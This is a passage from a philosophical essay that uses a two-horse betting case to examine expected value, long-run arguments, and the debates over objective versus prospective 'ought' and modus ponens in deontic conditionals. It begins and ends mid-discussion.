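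Suppose the agent can bet on a long series of independent races, all with the same odds and stakes. To finish ahead of someone who never bets, she has to win more than 10/19 of her bets.

| Races | Average total from betting on every race | Chance of finishing ahead of someone who never bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 50% |
| 100 | −50 | 31% |
| 1,000 | −500 | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | −5,000 | less than one in 10 million |

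The average loss takes many races to show because it is small compared with the stakes. After a hundred races, nearly a third of the people who bet on every one would still be ahead.

Past results don't help her predict the next race, so it makes no difference whether she always backs A, alternates between the horses or follows her hunches. She knows that one list of a hundred picks would win every race and bring her 900. But there are $2^{100}$ possible lists, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and any method she could use has only one chance in that number of producing the right one. She therefore can't rely on any policy to win every race. The policies she can adopt are to bet often, seldom or never, and each bet loses her half a unit on average.

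Robert also appeals to the long run. He thinks an agent should accumulate comparative utility, and he conjectures that over a long series of identical and independent choices, his rule and expected value always recommend the same thing. The races are a counterexample if each bet can be placed in only one way. His rule then recommends betting a thousand times, at an average loss of 500, while expected value recommends never betting.

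### Doubts about the long run

Schwarz writes that someone who faces the same decision repeatedly is almost certain to get more in total by maximising expected value than by following any other rule. This is too strong if a rule may depend on earlier results. Suppose the agent bets until she is ahead and then stops. She has a one-half chance of being ahead after the first race, and a one-eighth chance of losing once and then winning twice, which leaves her 8 up. So if there are at least three races, she has at least a 62.5% chance of beating someone who never bets. But she loses heavily when her luck stays bad, and her average result is still below zero. The long-run argument counts against betting on every race, but it doesn't show that every policy with a lower average will probably end up behind.

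Schwarz himself doubts the argument because nobody faces the same decision indefinitely. He answers that a thousand repetitions are often enough, and that the argument also covers a series of different decisions if their states are independent and their probabilities and values are not too extreme. His more serious worry concerns investors. If a startup has a 20% chance of paying back ten times what you put in, and otherwise pays back nothing, you double your money on average. If you invest everything you have in this way ten times in a row, your expected wealth is 1,024 times what you started with, but the probability that you go bankrupt is about 0.9999999.

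This does not contradict the law of large numbers, because an investor who has lost everything cannot invest again. Schwarz contrasts this investor with one who receives a new £100,000 each year and never reinvests her profits. Over ten years, she has about an 89% chance of at least one success, and a single success would bring her £1,000,000, as much as she would have if she had left all the money in the bank without interest. An agent with only 10 units is more like the first investor, since one losing ticket would end her betting.

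The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* adds that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and that it is unclear why facts about repeated gambles should bear on such choices. Trials may also affect one another. If one course of antibiotics fails, for example, the next is more likely to fail too. And even over many trials, an agent is only very likely, not certain, to come out near the average. A series of a thousand races also happens only once, so the long-run argument replaces a single uncertain result with a single nearly certain one. It still assumes that a rational agent should go by what is nearly certain.

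*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) starts from a weaker assumption, stochastic dominance, which is the principle that, other things being equal, you should prefer a given probability of a better payoff to the same probability of a worse one. Applied directly to the race, the principle doesn't rank the options, because keeping the money gives a better chance of getting at least 0 and a bet gives a better chance of getting at least 9. The paper argues that, under plausible conditions on what the agent knows, stochastic dominance still gives most of the ordinary advice of expected value theory but lets her turn down tiny chances of astronomical payoffs.

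### What the axioms add

Another defence of expected value applies even to a choice made only once. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, we can assign values to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. One axiom is transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must prefer X to Z. Another is independence, which requires that her preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

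The usual argument for the axioms is that people who violate them will make choices that are plainly bad for them. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X might pay a penny for each exchange and end up with what she had at the start, three pence poorer. Schwarz points out that she could avoid this by thinking ahead, but he also describes a sequence of offers that costs her a penny even if she foresees every step. Robert denies that such cases count against his theory, because they exploit people who choose according to their preferences, whereas his agents choose by comparative utility. But an agent who bets at the races for that reason still loses as much money as one who makes the same bet for any other reason.

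Not everyone accepts the axioms as requirements of rationality. In Schwarz's retelling of an example from Maurice Allais, an urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. Many people would rather have £1,200 if the ball is green than £1,000 if it is green or blue. But if both gambles also pay £1,000 on red, the second becomes a sure £1,000, and many of the same people now prefer it. The independence axiom forbids this switch, because in each choice both gambles pay the same on red. Schwarz sees nothing incoherent in wanting a predictable result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing view but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

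If we assume that money measures value for the agent, the axioms require her to prefer keeping her money. Without that assumption, she could satisfy all of them and still bet, if gaining 9 mattered more to her than losing 10. Like the expected value formula, the axioms take into account only prizes and probabilities, so the certainty that one ticket will win does not affect her preference. Robert accepts such axioms for preferences but denies that they govern choice. Without his rule for listing options in full, his agent would place a bet even though she would prefer keeping her money to either bet.

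## Choosing the question: best outcome or best prospect?

The agent may accept this arithmetic and still doubt that it settles what she ought to do. If what she ought to do depends on which option will in fact turn out best, she already knows that she ought not to keep her money. Moral philosophers have argued for more than a century over whether it does, mostly using cases where lives or health are at stake, and much of what they say applies to the bet.

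### Moore and actual results

G. E. Moore held in 1912 that an act is right if its actual consequences are at least as good as those of anything else the agent could have done, whatever she had reason to expect. This is the consequentialist form of objectivism, and Hájek still gives much the same formula as the standard one. Bertrand Russell had appealed to an act's probable consequences. Broad (1914) compared the two theories and called Moore's simpler but, at first sight, much more paradoxical.

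W. D. Ross later illustrated the paradox with a driver who comes out of a side road into a main road without slowing down and, by luck, meets no traffic. On Moore's view she has done nothing wrong. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, applies Moore's own answer to the case, which is that she may well be to blame for driving like that, but it doesn't follow that she acted wrongly.

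Peter Graham, a recent defender of objectivism, separates blame from wrongness even further. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, he imagines that Chen can turn on a light to help Gomez look for her wallet. Chen has no way of knowing that flipping the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. According to the objectivist, flipping the switch is wrong, but Chen would be blameless, like someone who mistakenly takes a stranger's identical jacket from a cloakroom. She would even be to blame for leaving the switch alone, because as far as she knows, she would be refusing help that she could easily give.

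It seems obvious that a man ought to take the course he has every reason to think will turn out best, even if it later turns out badly. Moore replied that we are justified in saying so before he acts, because it is probably true, even though it may in fact be false. This reply covers Peterson's heart patient, whose operation had a 92.9% chance of turning out best, but not the agent at the races. Keeping the money has zero probability of turning out best, so if Moore is right about what "ought" means, nobody who understands the bet is justified in telling her that she ought to keep it.

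### The drugs and the miners

Frank Jackson gave a moral example of this gap in 1991, which Mason (2013) quotes in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

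Zimmerman later put numbers on the case, which Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, sets out in a table. With Jackson's letters for the drugs, it looks like this:

| | B is the cure (0.5) | C is the cure (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug B | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apart from the last row, this case has the same structure as the horse race, with higher stakes. Jill knows that one of the other drugs would do John more good than drug A. But if B is the cure with probability $p$, giving it has an expected value of $150p - 100$, which is more than drug A's 40 only if $p$ is above 14/15, or about 93%.

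Donald Regan had published a case with the same structure in 1980, and Derek Parfit made it famous as a story about miners. In the usual version, ten miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the water is rising. The rescuers think each shaft equally likely, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live. If they block the other one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and drowns only the miner lowest down.

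Blocking neither shaft saves nine people for certain, while blocking either one saves five on average. Almost everyone thinks that the rescuers should block neither. Yet they know that one man will then die, and that one of the two things they decided against would have saved him along with the rest. (Logicians use the same case to test rules for reasoning with "if".)

Jackson's argument from the drug case has three steps:

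1. Jill knows that prescribing drug A will not have the best result.
2. Jill plainly ought to prescribe drug A.
3. So the "ought" that guides her choice is not about which act has the best result.

Jackson thinks this "ought" is the central one in ethics because, when we act, we have to use what is available to us at the time, not what would be available to a god-like being who knows everything (quoted in Heydari Fard 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*). He remains a consequentialist, but he thinks agents ought to maximise expected moral value. Moral theory determines how good the outcomes are, and the agent's beliefs supply the probabilities.

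The case also rules out a compromise an objectivist might offer, that if Jill cannot find out which act is right, she should do whatever is most likely to be right. B and C each have an even chance of being right and A has none, so following this advice would mean gambling with John's life to improve on A, which is already nearly as good as a cure.

Resisting Jackson requires denying the second step. Mason reports that Fred Feldman denies it, describing a case with the same structure and insisting that the agent ought to choose whatever would in fact be best. Mason therefore thinks the example alone isn't an argument. But Feldman's answer is hard to accept without some explanation of why a good doctor would prescribe drug A.

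### Graham: a small wrong to avoid the risk of a great one

Graham gave such an explanation in 2010. He agrees that a conscientious Jill would prescribe drug A and that she would be acting wrongly in doing so. But some wrongs are more serious than others, and killing John is much more serious than only partly curing him. A conscientious person cares about how wrong her acts are, so she may knowingly do a minor wrong when every alternative might be a grave one. As Hurka explains it, an objectivist can tell Jill to minimise the expected serious wrongness of her act rather than the probability that it is wrong. A later chapter, *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, defends the same picture of the conscientious person.

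Suppose we measure how wrong an act is by how far its result falls short of the best available. Drug A falls 10 short whichever drug is the cure. Drug B falls short by either 0 or 150, which is 75 on average. This average shortfall is the act's expected regret, so an objectivist who minimizes expected wrongness will choose as decision theory recommends, and at the races she will decline to bet. She differs from Jackson only in believing that she has done something slightly wrong.

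Her choices may change if she measures wrongness differently. Graham describes the conscientious person as punctilious about wrongdoing, and such a person might add a fixed amount of wrongness, $c$, for any wrong act, however little value is lost. Keeping the money then has an expected wrongness of $9 + c$, and a bet has an expected wrongness of $\tfrac{1}{2}(19 + c)$. She should therefore bet whenever $c$ is more than 1, whereas Jill should gamble on B or C only if $c$ is more than 130. Graham's reply works in the drug case for a wide range of values of $c$, but it supports keeping the money only if wrongness is close to proportional to the value lost.

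In *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, Wedgwood objects to minimising expected wrongness with a case from Seth Lazar. Someone is trying to kill Alice, and she can save herself only by killing Bill and using his body as a shield. She is almost certain that Bill ordered the attack. Killing him is permissible if he did, but gravely wrong if he didn't. Letting herself die certainly wouldn't be wrong. To minimise expected wrongness, Alice would therefore have to let herself die. Since nobody is ever completely certain in such situations, nobody following this rule could ever kill in self-defence.

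An objectivist who measures wrongness by lost value can avoid this result by counting Alice's death as a loss. But he must then say that it is wrong of Alice to give up her life whenever keeping it would be better overall, and most people would call that sacrifice generous. The objection doesn't affect the bet, where every option might be wrong in Graham's sense.

Graham also has to explain what we mean when we say that Jill ought to prescribe drug A, if morally she ought not to. According to Smith, Graham answers that this "ought" is pragmatic, meaning that it concerns only what serves someone's goals. A devil could use it in deciding to cause a plague instead of an earthquake because a plague would bring more suffering. Smith objects that we would still say Jill ought to give John drug A even if she had no interest in acting morally. Graham later replied that the goals we have in mind are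 the ones she ideally ought to have. Smith answers that there are financial and athletic ideals as well as moral ones, and that if we mean the moral ideal, the "ought" is a moral one after all.

Graham's pragmatic "ought" seems to be enough in the racing example. Nobody thinks the agent has a moral duty to keep her money, and the advice to keep it is about how to pursue what she wants.

A deeper objection is that wrongness is not what an agent should ultimately care about. The blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) describes someone who will later be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing, and who will probably choose, wrongly, to help only a little. She now learns that she may lose the first two options through no fault of her own. If she does, she will do nothing, and that will not be wrong. If avoiding wrongdoing were her ultimate aim,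 she should welcome the news, but a decent person would be sorry. According to the post, such a person cares about how good her options are, objectively and by degrees, and should choose the option with the best prospect of achieving that good. The post suggests that objectivists stress the first claim and subjectivists the second, and that hardly anyone would deny either.

### What advisers say

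Graham has a separate argument for objectivism, based on how we give advice. Suppose I have promised Kenneth to turn on a light at six o'clock. All my evidence indicates that it isn't six yet, but you know that it is, and you tell me that I am obliged to turn it on. Graham thinks what you say is true. If so, my obligation doesn't depend on my evidence.

Similarly, at the races, a stable hand who knows that A will win might tell the agent that she ought to bet on A. It would be strange for her to reply, "That's false, because on my evidence I ought to keep my money."

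Mason takes the remark as shorthand for "the evidence I have points to A". If a reliable colleague told Jill to prescribe B, she would ask what he knew rather than contradict him or simply obey, and once he had told her, they would have the same evidence. *What's at Stake* adds that people with only slightly better information give advice in the same way. If the stable hand knew just enough to put A's chances at 60%, a bet on A would be worth 1.4 on average, and he would still say that the bettor ought to choose A, though A might lose. So the way we give advice doesn't show that "ought" refers to all the facts. It fits equally well with the view that "ought" refers to the best evidence in the conversation.

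### Zimmerman: the best prospect is what makes an act right

Zimmerman thinks Jill does nothing wrong by prescribing drug A. On his view, called prospectivism, an act is obligatory if and only if it gives the agent a better prospect of doing what suits her situation than any alternative does. He offers this as an account of what is really right, whereas Graham would speak only of what a conscientious person would do.

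Zimmerman adapts Jackson's case to answer Moore. You are a doctor driving to a patient, and you reach a fork with three roads. Road A will take 30 minutes. Of roads B and C, one will take 25 minutes and the other two hours because of roadworks, and you don't know which. If B is the fast road, Moore has to say you ought to take it. Zimmerman says you ought to take A, although you know it isn't the fastest. If B and C are equally likely to be the fast road, each would take 72.5 minutes on average.

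The safe option isn't always the right one on this view. If the patient will die unless you arrive within 25 minutes, road A is useless and you ought to take B or C. The same is true of any all-or-nothing aim. Zimmerman considers a borrowed book he has promised to return by Friday. If all that matters is whether it arrives, the best prospect is the method most likely to get it there. But suppose its condition matters too, and one delivery service will return it in fairly good condition, while of two others, one would return it in slightly better condition and the other would mangle it. Then he should use the first service rather than gamble on one of the other two.

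Moore might say that the doctor who gambles on the roads is to blame but has not acted wrongly. Zimmerman imagines that the doctor tosses a coin to choose between B and C and happens to get the fast road. The patient is relieved to see the doctor early, but is angry when he learns how the doctor chose. Zimmerman thinks the patient is right to be angry, because the doctor wronged him by exposing him to an unnecessary risk. I doubt that an objectivist has to accept this.

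The anger shows that you were reckless. Moore can accept this and still ask whether a reckless act that helped the patient was also wrong.

Debts seem to favour the objectivist. If I owe you $100 and send it by the most reliable method available, but it never arrives, it is natural to say that I still haven't done what I was obliged to do. Zimmerman replies that I may still have a debt in some sense, but that I was obliged only to do what gave me the best prospect of repaying you, and that you had no right to anything more. People who are sure that the gambling doctor wronged his patient may still find prospectivism too lenient towards an unlucky debtor.

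Zimmerman holds that an agent's obligations depend on what her available evidence would justify her in believing, not on her own opinions. If her opinions settled what she ought to do, a vile act would become right as soon as she thought it suitable, and there would be no point in conscientiously finding out what her obligations were. Jackson instead uses the beliefs she actually has, and Mason objects that these might be crazy. If an agent bets on A because of a dream, for example, the bet may have a good prospect given her beliefs but a poor one given her evidence.

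Mason also defends prospectivism, arguing that we already take risk into account when we judge what is right. Jill obviously shouldn't prescribe B, because it might kill John. Mason doesn't rely on the claim that prospectivism guides action better, since what a reasonable person would do on the evidence can't guide someone who is unable to work it out.

According to Mason, recommending an option known to be second best makes sense only if there is something good about that option. A partial cure is still worth having, and so is the money the agent would otherwise risk. Mason contrasts this with an absolute rule to honour one's parents. Suppose you know that one attitude would dishonour them slightly. Of two others, one would honour them and one would dishonour them terribly, but you don't know which. If only honouring them counts, the first attitude has nothing to recommend it, and the rule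 gives you no advice. Similarly, a recipe for sponge cake may tell you to use brown sugar if you have no white, but it has no advice for someone without eggs.

### Two oughts

Perhaps Moore and Zimmerman are each right about a different sense of "ought". In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) gives a case modelled on the miners, in which an agent must take exactly one of three closed boxes. She knows that the middle box contains $9, and that one of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other nothing. She thinks the $10 is equally likely to be in either outer box, and it is in fact in the right-hand one. Spencer concludes that she is objectively required to take the right-hand box and rationally required to take the middle one.

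On Spencer's account, both requirements come from value. An option is objectively permissible because it has the highest actual value, and here the boxes are worth 0, 9 and 10. An option is rationally permissible because it maximises some other quantity. The usual candidate is expected value, which is 9 for the middle box and 5 for each of the others, but Spencer thinks the relevant quantity varies from one decision to another.

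Zimmerman objects that distinguishing what someone objectively ought to do from what she subjectively ought to do doesn't help her choose. She is asking a single question, and if we tell her that objectively she ought to do one thing and subjectively another, she will want to know which of them to do. Graham disagrees with Zimmerman about almost everything else here, but he makes the same objection. He says that a conscientious person who asks what it would be wrong for her to do is asking one question, and that objectivists and their opponents disagree about its answer.

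*What's at Stake* gives the two oughts different roles. What you objectively ought to choose is what an ideal observer would hope you choose. What you rationally ought to choose is the sensible option, and if you fail to choose it, something has gone wrong with you as an agent. When you deliberate, you should decide by the rational ought.

The agent doesn't know which box holds the $10, so she cannot just decide to do what she objectively ought to do. If someone told her, her evidence would change and the same box would be the right choice in both senses. But Smith notices that an agent can still be torn between the two oughts. Jill doesn't know which drug she objectively ought to prescribe, but she knows that she objectively ought not to prescribe the safe one. Similarly, the agent at the races knows that she objectively ought not to keep her money, and she can easily comply by betting on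 either horse.

She has a good reason not to, because complying might make things much worse. She can't work out how much she stands to lose by taking or avoiding an option just from knowing that it isn't the best, and she cares about the amount.

A defender of two oughts can therefore answer Zimmerman's question by telling the agent to follow the rational one. The objective ought is still useful after the race, when the bettor says she should have bet on A, or when Jill discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure and resolves to test for it next time. But if the objective ought never settles a choice on its own, Zimmerman may say that the agent was never asking about it. The two views then differ mainly over whether the word "ought" applies to the verdict reached in hindsight as well as to the one reached beforehand.

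### Can a prospect itself be better?

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that only outcomes are better or worse, and that uncertainty matters only when we ask what to do. John Broome rejects this and treats prospects as better or worse too, so the theory of value covers uncertain options. If a prospect is better when its expected value is higher, keeping the money is better than either bet, as well as more rational.

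The agent knows that one of the bets has a better outcome than keeping the money, though she doesn't know which, but neither bet is a better prospect. If we compare prospects, keeping the money is her best option, and decision theory recommends it. The remaining disagreement is between two kinds of goodness, one for prospects and one for outcomes.

How good a prospect is depends on whose probabilities we use. Suppose the race is over and the result is in a sealed envelope. Each ticket still has an even chance on the agent's evidence, so keeping the money is the better prospect. But if we use objective chances, one ticket is now certain to pay and is a better prospect than keeping the money. The agent knows this, so she again knows that there is a better option without knowing which it is. We can avoid this only by letting the value of a prospect depend on someone's evidence, and then the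 same ticket can be a good prospect for a clerk who has looked in the envelope and a bad one for her.

Wedgwood shows how a consequentialist could use both objective chances and probabilities that reflect the agent's evidence. The act with the highest expected value is objectively permissible if the probabilities are chances, and subjectively permissible if they reflect the evidence. In a case he adapts from Douglas Portmore, chance seems to matter even to the objective ought. A demon tells Ka'eo, who is playing darts, that if he throws and hits the bullseye, 10,000 people will each get a small reward, and if he throws and misses, an innocent person will die. Ka'eo puts down the dart. If Hájek is right about coins that nobody tosses, there may be no truth about whether Ka'eo would have hit the bullseye. Whether he was objectively permitted to throw must then depend on his chance of hitting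 it, because even an objectivist can compare only prospects when there is no fact about the best outcome.

Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies (1992) hold that value belongs to outcomes and treat expected value as an estimate of it. The agent cares about objective value but cannot observe it in advance, so she relies on her best estimate. Mason reports that Oddie and Menzies, too, want a theory that can guide action, and that they distinguish a version with subjective probabilities from one with objective probabilities.

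An expected value is a good estimate in the sense that it has the lowest expected squared error. For a bet on A, the expected value is −0.5. This estimate is certain to be wrong by 9.5, because the bet will bring either 9 or −10. By the same measure, 3.5 is the best estimate of a die roll, although a die cannot land on 3.5.

The trouble is that the estimates also put the options in an order that the agent knows to be wrong. They place keeping the money first, and she knows that it is second. A house buyer who goes by a surveyor's estimates can at least hope that the house with the highest estimate is worth the most. The difference comes from the order in which we average and choose the best:

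$$\sum_s p(s)\,\max_a v(a,s) = 9 \qquad\qquad \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,v(a,s) = 0$$

She estimates that the best option is worth 9, but there is no particular option that she estimates to be worth more than 0.

Mason criticises a similar idea of Julia Driver's, that what Jill ought to do depends somehow on what is objectively best. Mason thinks prescribing drug A is not a way of aiming at the best act or of getting as close to it as possible. This objection is fair if the estimates are meant to identify the best option. It is weaker if they estimate how much value each option will bring, because an agent who wants more value can use them without believing that they rank the options correctly.

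Suppose the agent keeps her money and A wins. On Broome's view, she still chose the better prospect, even though a bet on A would have had a better outcome. For Oddie and Menzies, the −0.5 she assigned to that bet was only an estimate of its value, and once the result is known, it can be replaced with the correct value, 9.

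## Testing the argument that you should bet whoever wins

The agent might still try to argue her way to a bet by taking the horses one at a time:

1. If A wins, I ought to bet on A.
2. If B wins, I ought to bet on B.
3. Either A or B will win.
4. So either I ought to bet on A or I ought to bet on B.

The premises all sound right, but the conclusion conflicts with the advice to keep her money. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) gives the same argument about the trapped miners. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B, so it seems the rescuers ought to block one or the other. But they plainly ought to block neither.

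The argument relies mainly on two rules, modus ponens and reasoning by cases. Modus ponens is the step from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". If the agent supposes that A wins, modus ponens lets her conclude that she ought to bet on A, and line 4 follows. Line 4 also follows if she supposes that B wins. Since one of the two suppositions must be true, reasoning by cases then lets her accept line 4 without supposing either.

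Kolodny and MacFarlane show that a shorter argument goes wrong even without reasoning by cases. The agent ought to keep her money, so it is false that she ought to bet on A. But if A wins, she ought to bet on A. Therefore A will not win. She could use the same argument to conclude that B will not win, although she knows that one of them will.

### Two senses or two contexts

If "ought" always has its rational sense, one of the first two premises is false. If A is going to win, premise 1 is false, because its first half is true but, on the agent's evidence, she ought not to bet on A. She can still say that if she *knows* A will win, she ought to bet on A. Kolodny and MacFarlane think that giving up the plainer conditionals, which come naturally to anyone deliberating, is a serious drawback. Charlow (2011), in *What we know and what to do*, defends them with a test that goes back to Frank Ramsey,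 in which we add the first half of the conditional to our information and see whether the second half is then true. If we add that A wins, the agent clearly ought to bet on A.

If "ought" is read objectively, premises 1 and 2 are true, because a bet on the winner has the best outcome. The conclusion that either she objectively ought to bet on A or she objectively ought to bet on B is also true. She goes wrong only when she takes this conclusion to tell her what it is rational to do. It is about what she objectively ought to do, so it doesn't conflict with "rationally, I ought to keep my money".

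Kolodny and MacFarlane object that two senses of "ought" are not enough. In a variant of their case, an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuers. He can see that blocking shaft A will guarantee nine survivors, and he tells them they ought to block it. Blocking A isn't the best act given all the facts, since one of the other two would save all ten, and it isn't the best act on the rescuers' evidence either. His "ought" would therefore need a third sense, and other advisers would need more.

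One could instead give "ought" a single meaning and let context determine whether it depends on circumstances or information, as Dowell does in *Contextualist Solutions to Three Puzzles about Practical Conditionals*. Dowell compares "hydrangeas can grow here", which is about soil and climate, with "hydrangeas might grow here", which is about what we know. To evaluate premise 1, we start with the possibilities that share the known circumstances of the race, such as the odds and the tickets on sale. "If A wins" narrows them to those in which A wins, and in the best of these the agent bets on A, so the premise is true. Premise 2 is true for the same reason. The conclusion follows by modus ponens and reasoning by cases, and it is true as a claim about circumstances that include the result. "I ought to keep my money" is also true, as a claim about the agent's information.

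Kolodny and MacFarlane object that such accounts must explain why the context shifts at just the right place within a single episode of deliberation. Dowell answers that the surrounding talk guides us. At the races, anyone who says that the agent ought to keep her money has been discussing odds and averages, whereas "either A or B will win" draws attention to the result. This seems plausible, and it makes the conclusion harmless. On Dowell's reading, line 4 means only that one of the bets is best given how the race will in fact go, which the agent knew before she began to argue.

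### Moving "ought" to the front

John Broome has proposed that in some conditionals "ought" governs the whole sentence. Premise 1 then becomes "it ought to be that, if A wins, I bet on A". On the usual semantics, this means that in every ideal possibility either A loses or she bets on A. Even if A wins, it doesn't follow that she bets on A in every ideal possibility, because B may win in some of them. This reading blocks the step to "I ought to bet on A" without rejecting modus ponens.

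But Charlow shows that the problem returns, as do Kolodny and MacFarlane. The agent's information must leave every ideal possibility open, so in each one either A or B wins. She bets on A in those where A wins, by premise 1, and on B in those where B wins, by premise 2. She therefore bets in every ideal possibility, so she ought to bet on one of the horses. If she keeps her money in any ideal possibility, a premise is false.

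Dowell adds an objection from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. Suppose the only laws are that there are to be no murders and that murderers go to jail. Nobody commits murder in any possibility that complies with both laws. On Broome's reading, "if there is a murder, the murderer must receive a million-dollar prize" would then be true, because he uses a kind of conditional that is true whenever its first half is false.

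Another proposal blocks the argument by treating "if … ought" as a single idiom meaning "ought, given that". Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that it would be miraculous if every known language happened to form this idiom from its words for "if" and "ought".

### One "ought" and changing information

Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution keeps a single "ought" and makes its truth relative to a body of information, which they represent as the set of possibilities it leaves open. "I ought to bet on A" is true relative to such a set if the agent bets on A in all the possibilities that are best in light of it. "If A wins" removes the possibilities in which A loses, and we evaluate the rest of the sentence relative to what remains. They leave open how to rank the possibilities. With expected value, the race looks like this:

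| Information | Bet on A | Bet on B | Keep the money | What the agent ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either horse may win | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Keep |
| A wins | 9 | −10 | 0 | Bet on A |
| B wins | −10 | 9 | 0 | Bet on B |

The second row makes premise 1 true, and the third makes premise 2 true. The conclusion has no "if" to rule out possibilities, so we evaluate it in the first row, where it is false. Modus ponens therefore fails. If A will in fact win, "if A wins, I ought to bet on A" and "A will win" are both true, but "I ought to bet on A" is false relative to what she knows.

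Kolodny and MacFarlane support giving up modus ponens with a counterexample from Vann McGee that doesn't involve "ought". Ronald Reagan and John Anderson were the Republicans in the American presidential race of 1980. Before the election, it was certain that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. A Republican did win. Yet it was false that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Anderson had almost no chance of beating the Democrat, Jimmy Carter.

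They also prove that modus ponens is still safe in most ordinary reasoning. It is safe when you already know the first half of the conditional, because adding it to what you know changes nothing. If the agent learns that A will win, she may conclude that she ought to bet on A. It is also generally safe when the second half doesn't depend on anyone's information. Suppose A's owner gets a cup if A wins, and B's owner gets one if B wins. Then one of them will get a cup, although nobody knows which.

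Charlow agrees that modus ponens fails here but doesn't think this explains the puzzle. Suppose that a possibility which is best on some information stays best when we learn more, as long as it remains open. Then any best possibility in which A wins would still be best after we learned that A wins, so the agent would have to bet on A in it. The same goes for B, so she would again bet in every best possibility. Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid this result because their ranking can change with the information. A possibility in which she keeps her money and A wins is among the best while she doesn't know who wins, but not once she knows.

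Charlow thinks this change has not been explained well enough, but the explanation is simple, at least in the betting case. A bet on A risks 10 as long as B might win, and when we suppose that A wins, we remove that risk.

Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) builds the agent's ignorance into the ranking in another way. The standard semantics ranks each possibility by its own result, so the best ones are those in which she bets on the horse that wins. Caso instead groups the possibilities by what she does in them and counts all the members of a group as equally good, so the ranking no longer separates winning bets on A from losing ones. Like Kolodny and MacFarlane, Caso gives up modus ponens, but doesn't need to make the truth of a proposition relative to information.

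### Keeping modus ponens

Willer (2012), in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, accepts that "ought" depends on information but denies that we must give up modus ponens. He instead changes what it means for a conclusion to follow from premises. He thinks each premise we reason from adds to our information, and we evaluate the conclusion relative to the result. Once the agent supposes that A wins, she evaluates the conclusion using the second row of the table, where "I ought to bet on A" is true, so modus ponens works.

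Willer has to give up reasoning by cases. Line 4 is true in the second and third rows but false in the first, and the agent has to return to the first row when she drops her suppositions. Willer also has to give up the principle that a new premise never overturns an old conclusion. In the shorter argument, the agent starts in the first row with "it is false that I ought to bet on A". She then supposes that A wins, which makes that sentence false, so she cannot use it to prove that A will lose.

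*Modus Ponens Defended* (2015) also keeps the rule by adopting an informational conception of logic. According to Mandelkern, on replies of this kind modus ponens may fail to preserve truth, but anyone who fully accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. The disagreement over modus ponens doesn't affect what the agent should do. Kolodny, MacFarlane and Willer agree that she ought to keep her money, and she can't use modus ponens to conclude outright that she ought to bet, because she accepts neither "A will win" nor "B will win".

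### The sure-thing principle

Decision theory has its own version of reasoning by cases. Savage imagined a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so Savage concluded that he should buy it now. According to this "sure-thing principle", if you would choose the same act on learning that an event will happen and on learning that it won't, you should choose it now.

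Maximizing expected value satisfies the principle if the choice doesn't affect the event's probability. The difference between two options' expected values is then an average of their differences in the two cases, so an option that does better in both has the higher expected value overall.

At the races, the agent would bet on A if she learned that A will win, and on B if she learned that B will win. These are different acts, so the principle doesn't apply.

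Betting on *something* has no fixed payoff, even though she may say she would do it in either case. If A wins, it brings 9 or −10 depending on which horse she picked, so we cannot give it a row in the table until we know how she picks. Suppose she tosses a coin. If A wins, her expected payoff is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−10) = −0.5, and it is the same if B wins. Whichever result she learned, she would rather keep her money than bet by coin toss, so by the sure-thing principle she should not bet this way.

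"Bet on the winner" would bring 9 in both cases, and some theories of "ought" seem to allow it. Schwarz points out in *Should you rescue the miners?* that many of these theories wrongly imply that if the miners are in shaft A, you ought to save all the miners. They would similarly imply that the agent ought to bet on the winner if A wins, and also if B wins. Schwarz's remedy is roughly to apply Deliberational Certainty, the test for options, to "ought" as well, and to base the test on what the agent herself knows. Supposing that A wins doesn't add to her knowledge, so "bet on the winner" still fails the test. If A wins, she ought to bet on A, and doing that would mean betting on the winner, but "bet on the winner" is not what she ought to do.

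Savage's sure-thing principle doesn't imply that she should reject keeping her money just because she would reject it whichever result she learned. The principle compares one option with one other, and keeping the money loses to a different option in each case. But hiring the broker who charges 2 brings 7 whoever wins, which is better than keeping the money in both cases, so the principle supports hiring him.

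### When reasoning by cases is safe

Reasoning by cases can go wrong even when the same act is better in every case. Dowell discusses an example that James Dreier took from Shakespeare. Before the Battle of Agincourt, Henry V argues against wishing for more soldiers. If the English win, it is better to have few, because the glory is greater. If they lose, it is better to have few, because the shame is less. So it is better to have few. Suppose we give the outcomes these values:

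| | Win | Lose | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few soldiers | 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 28 |
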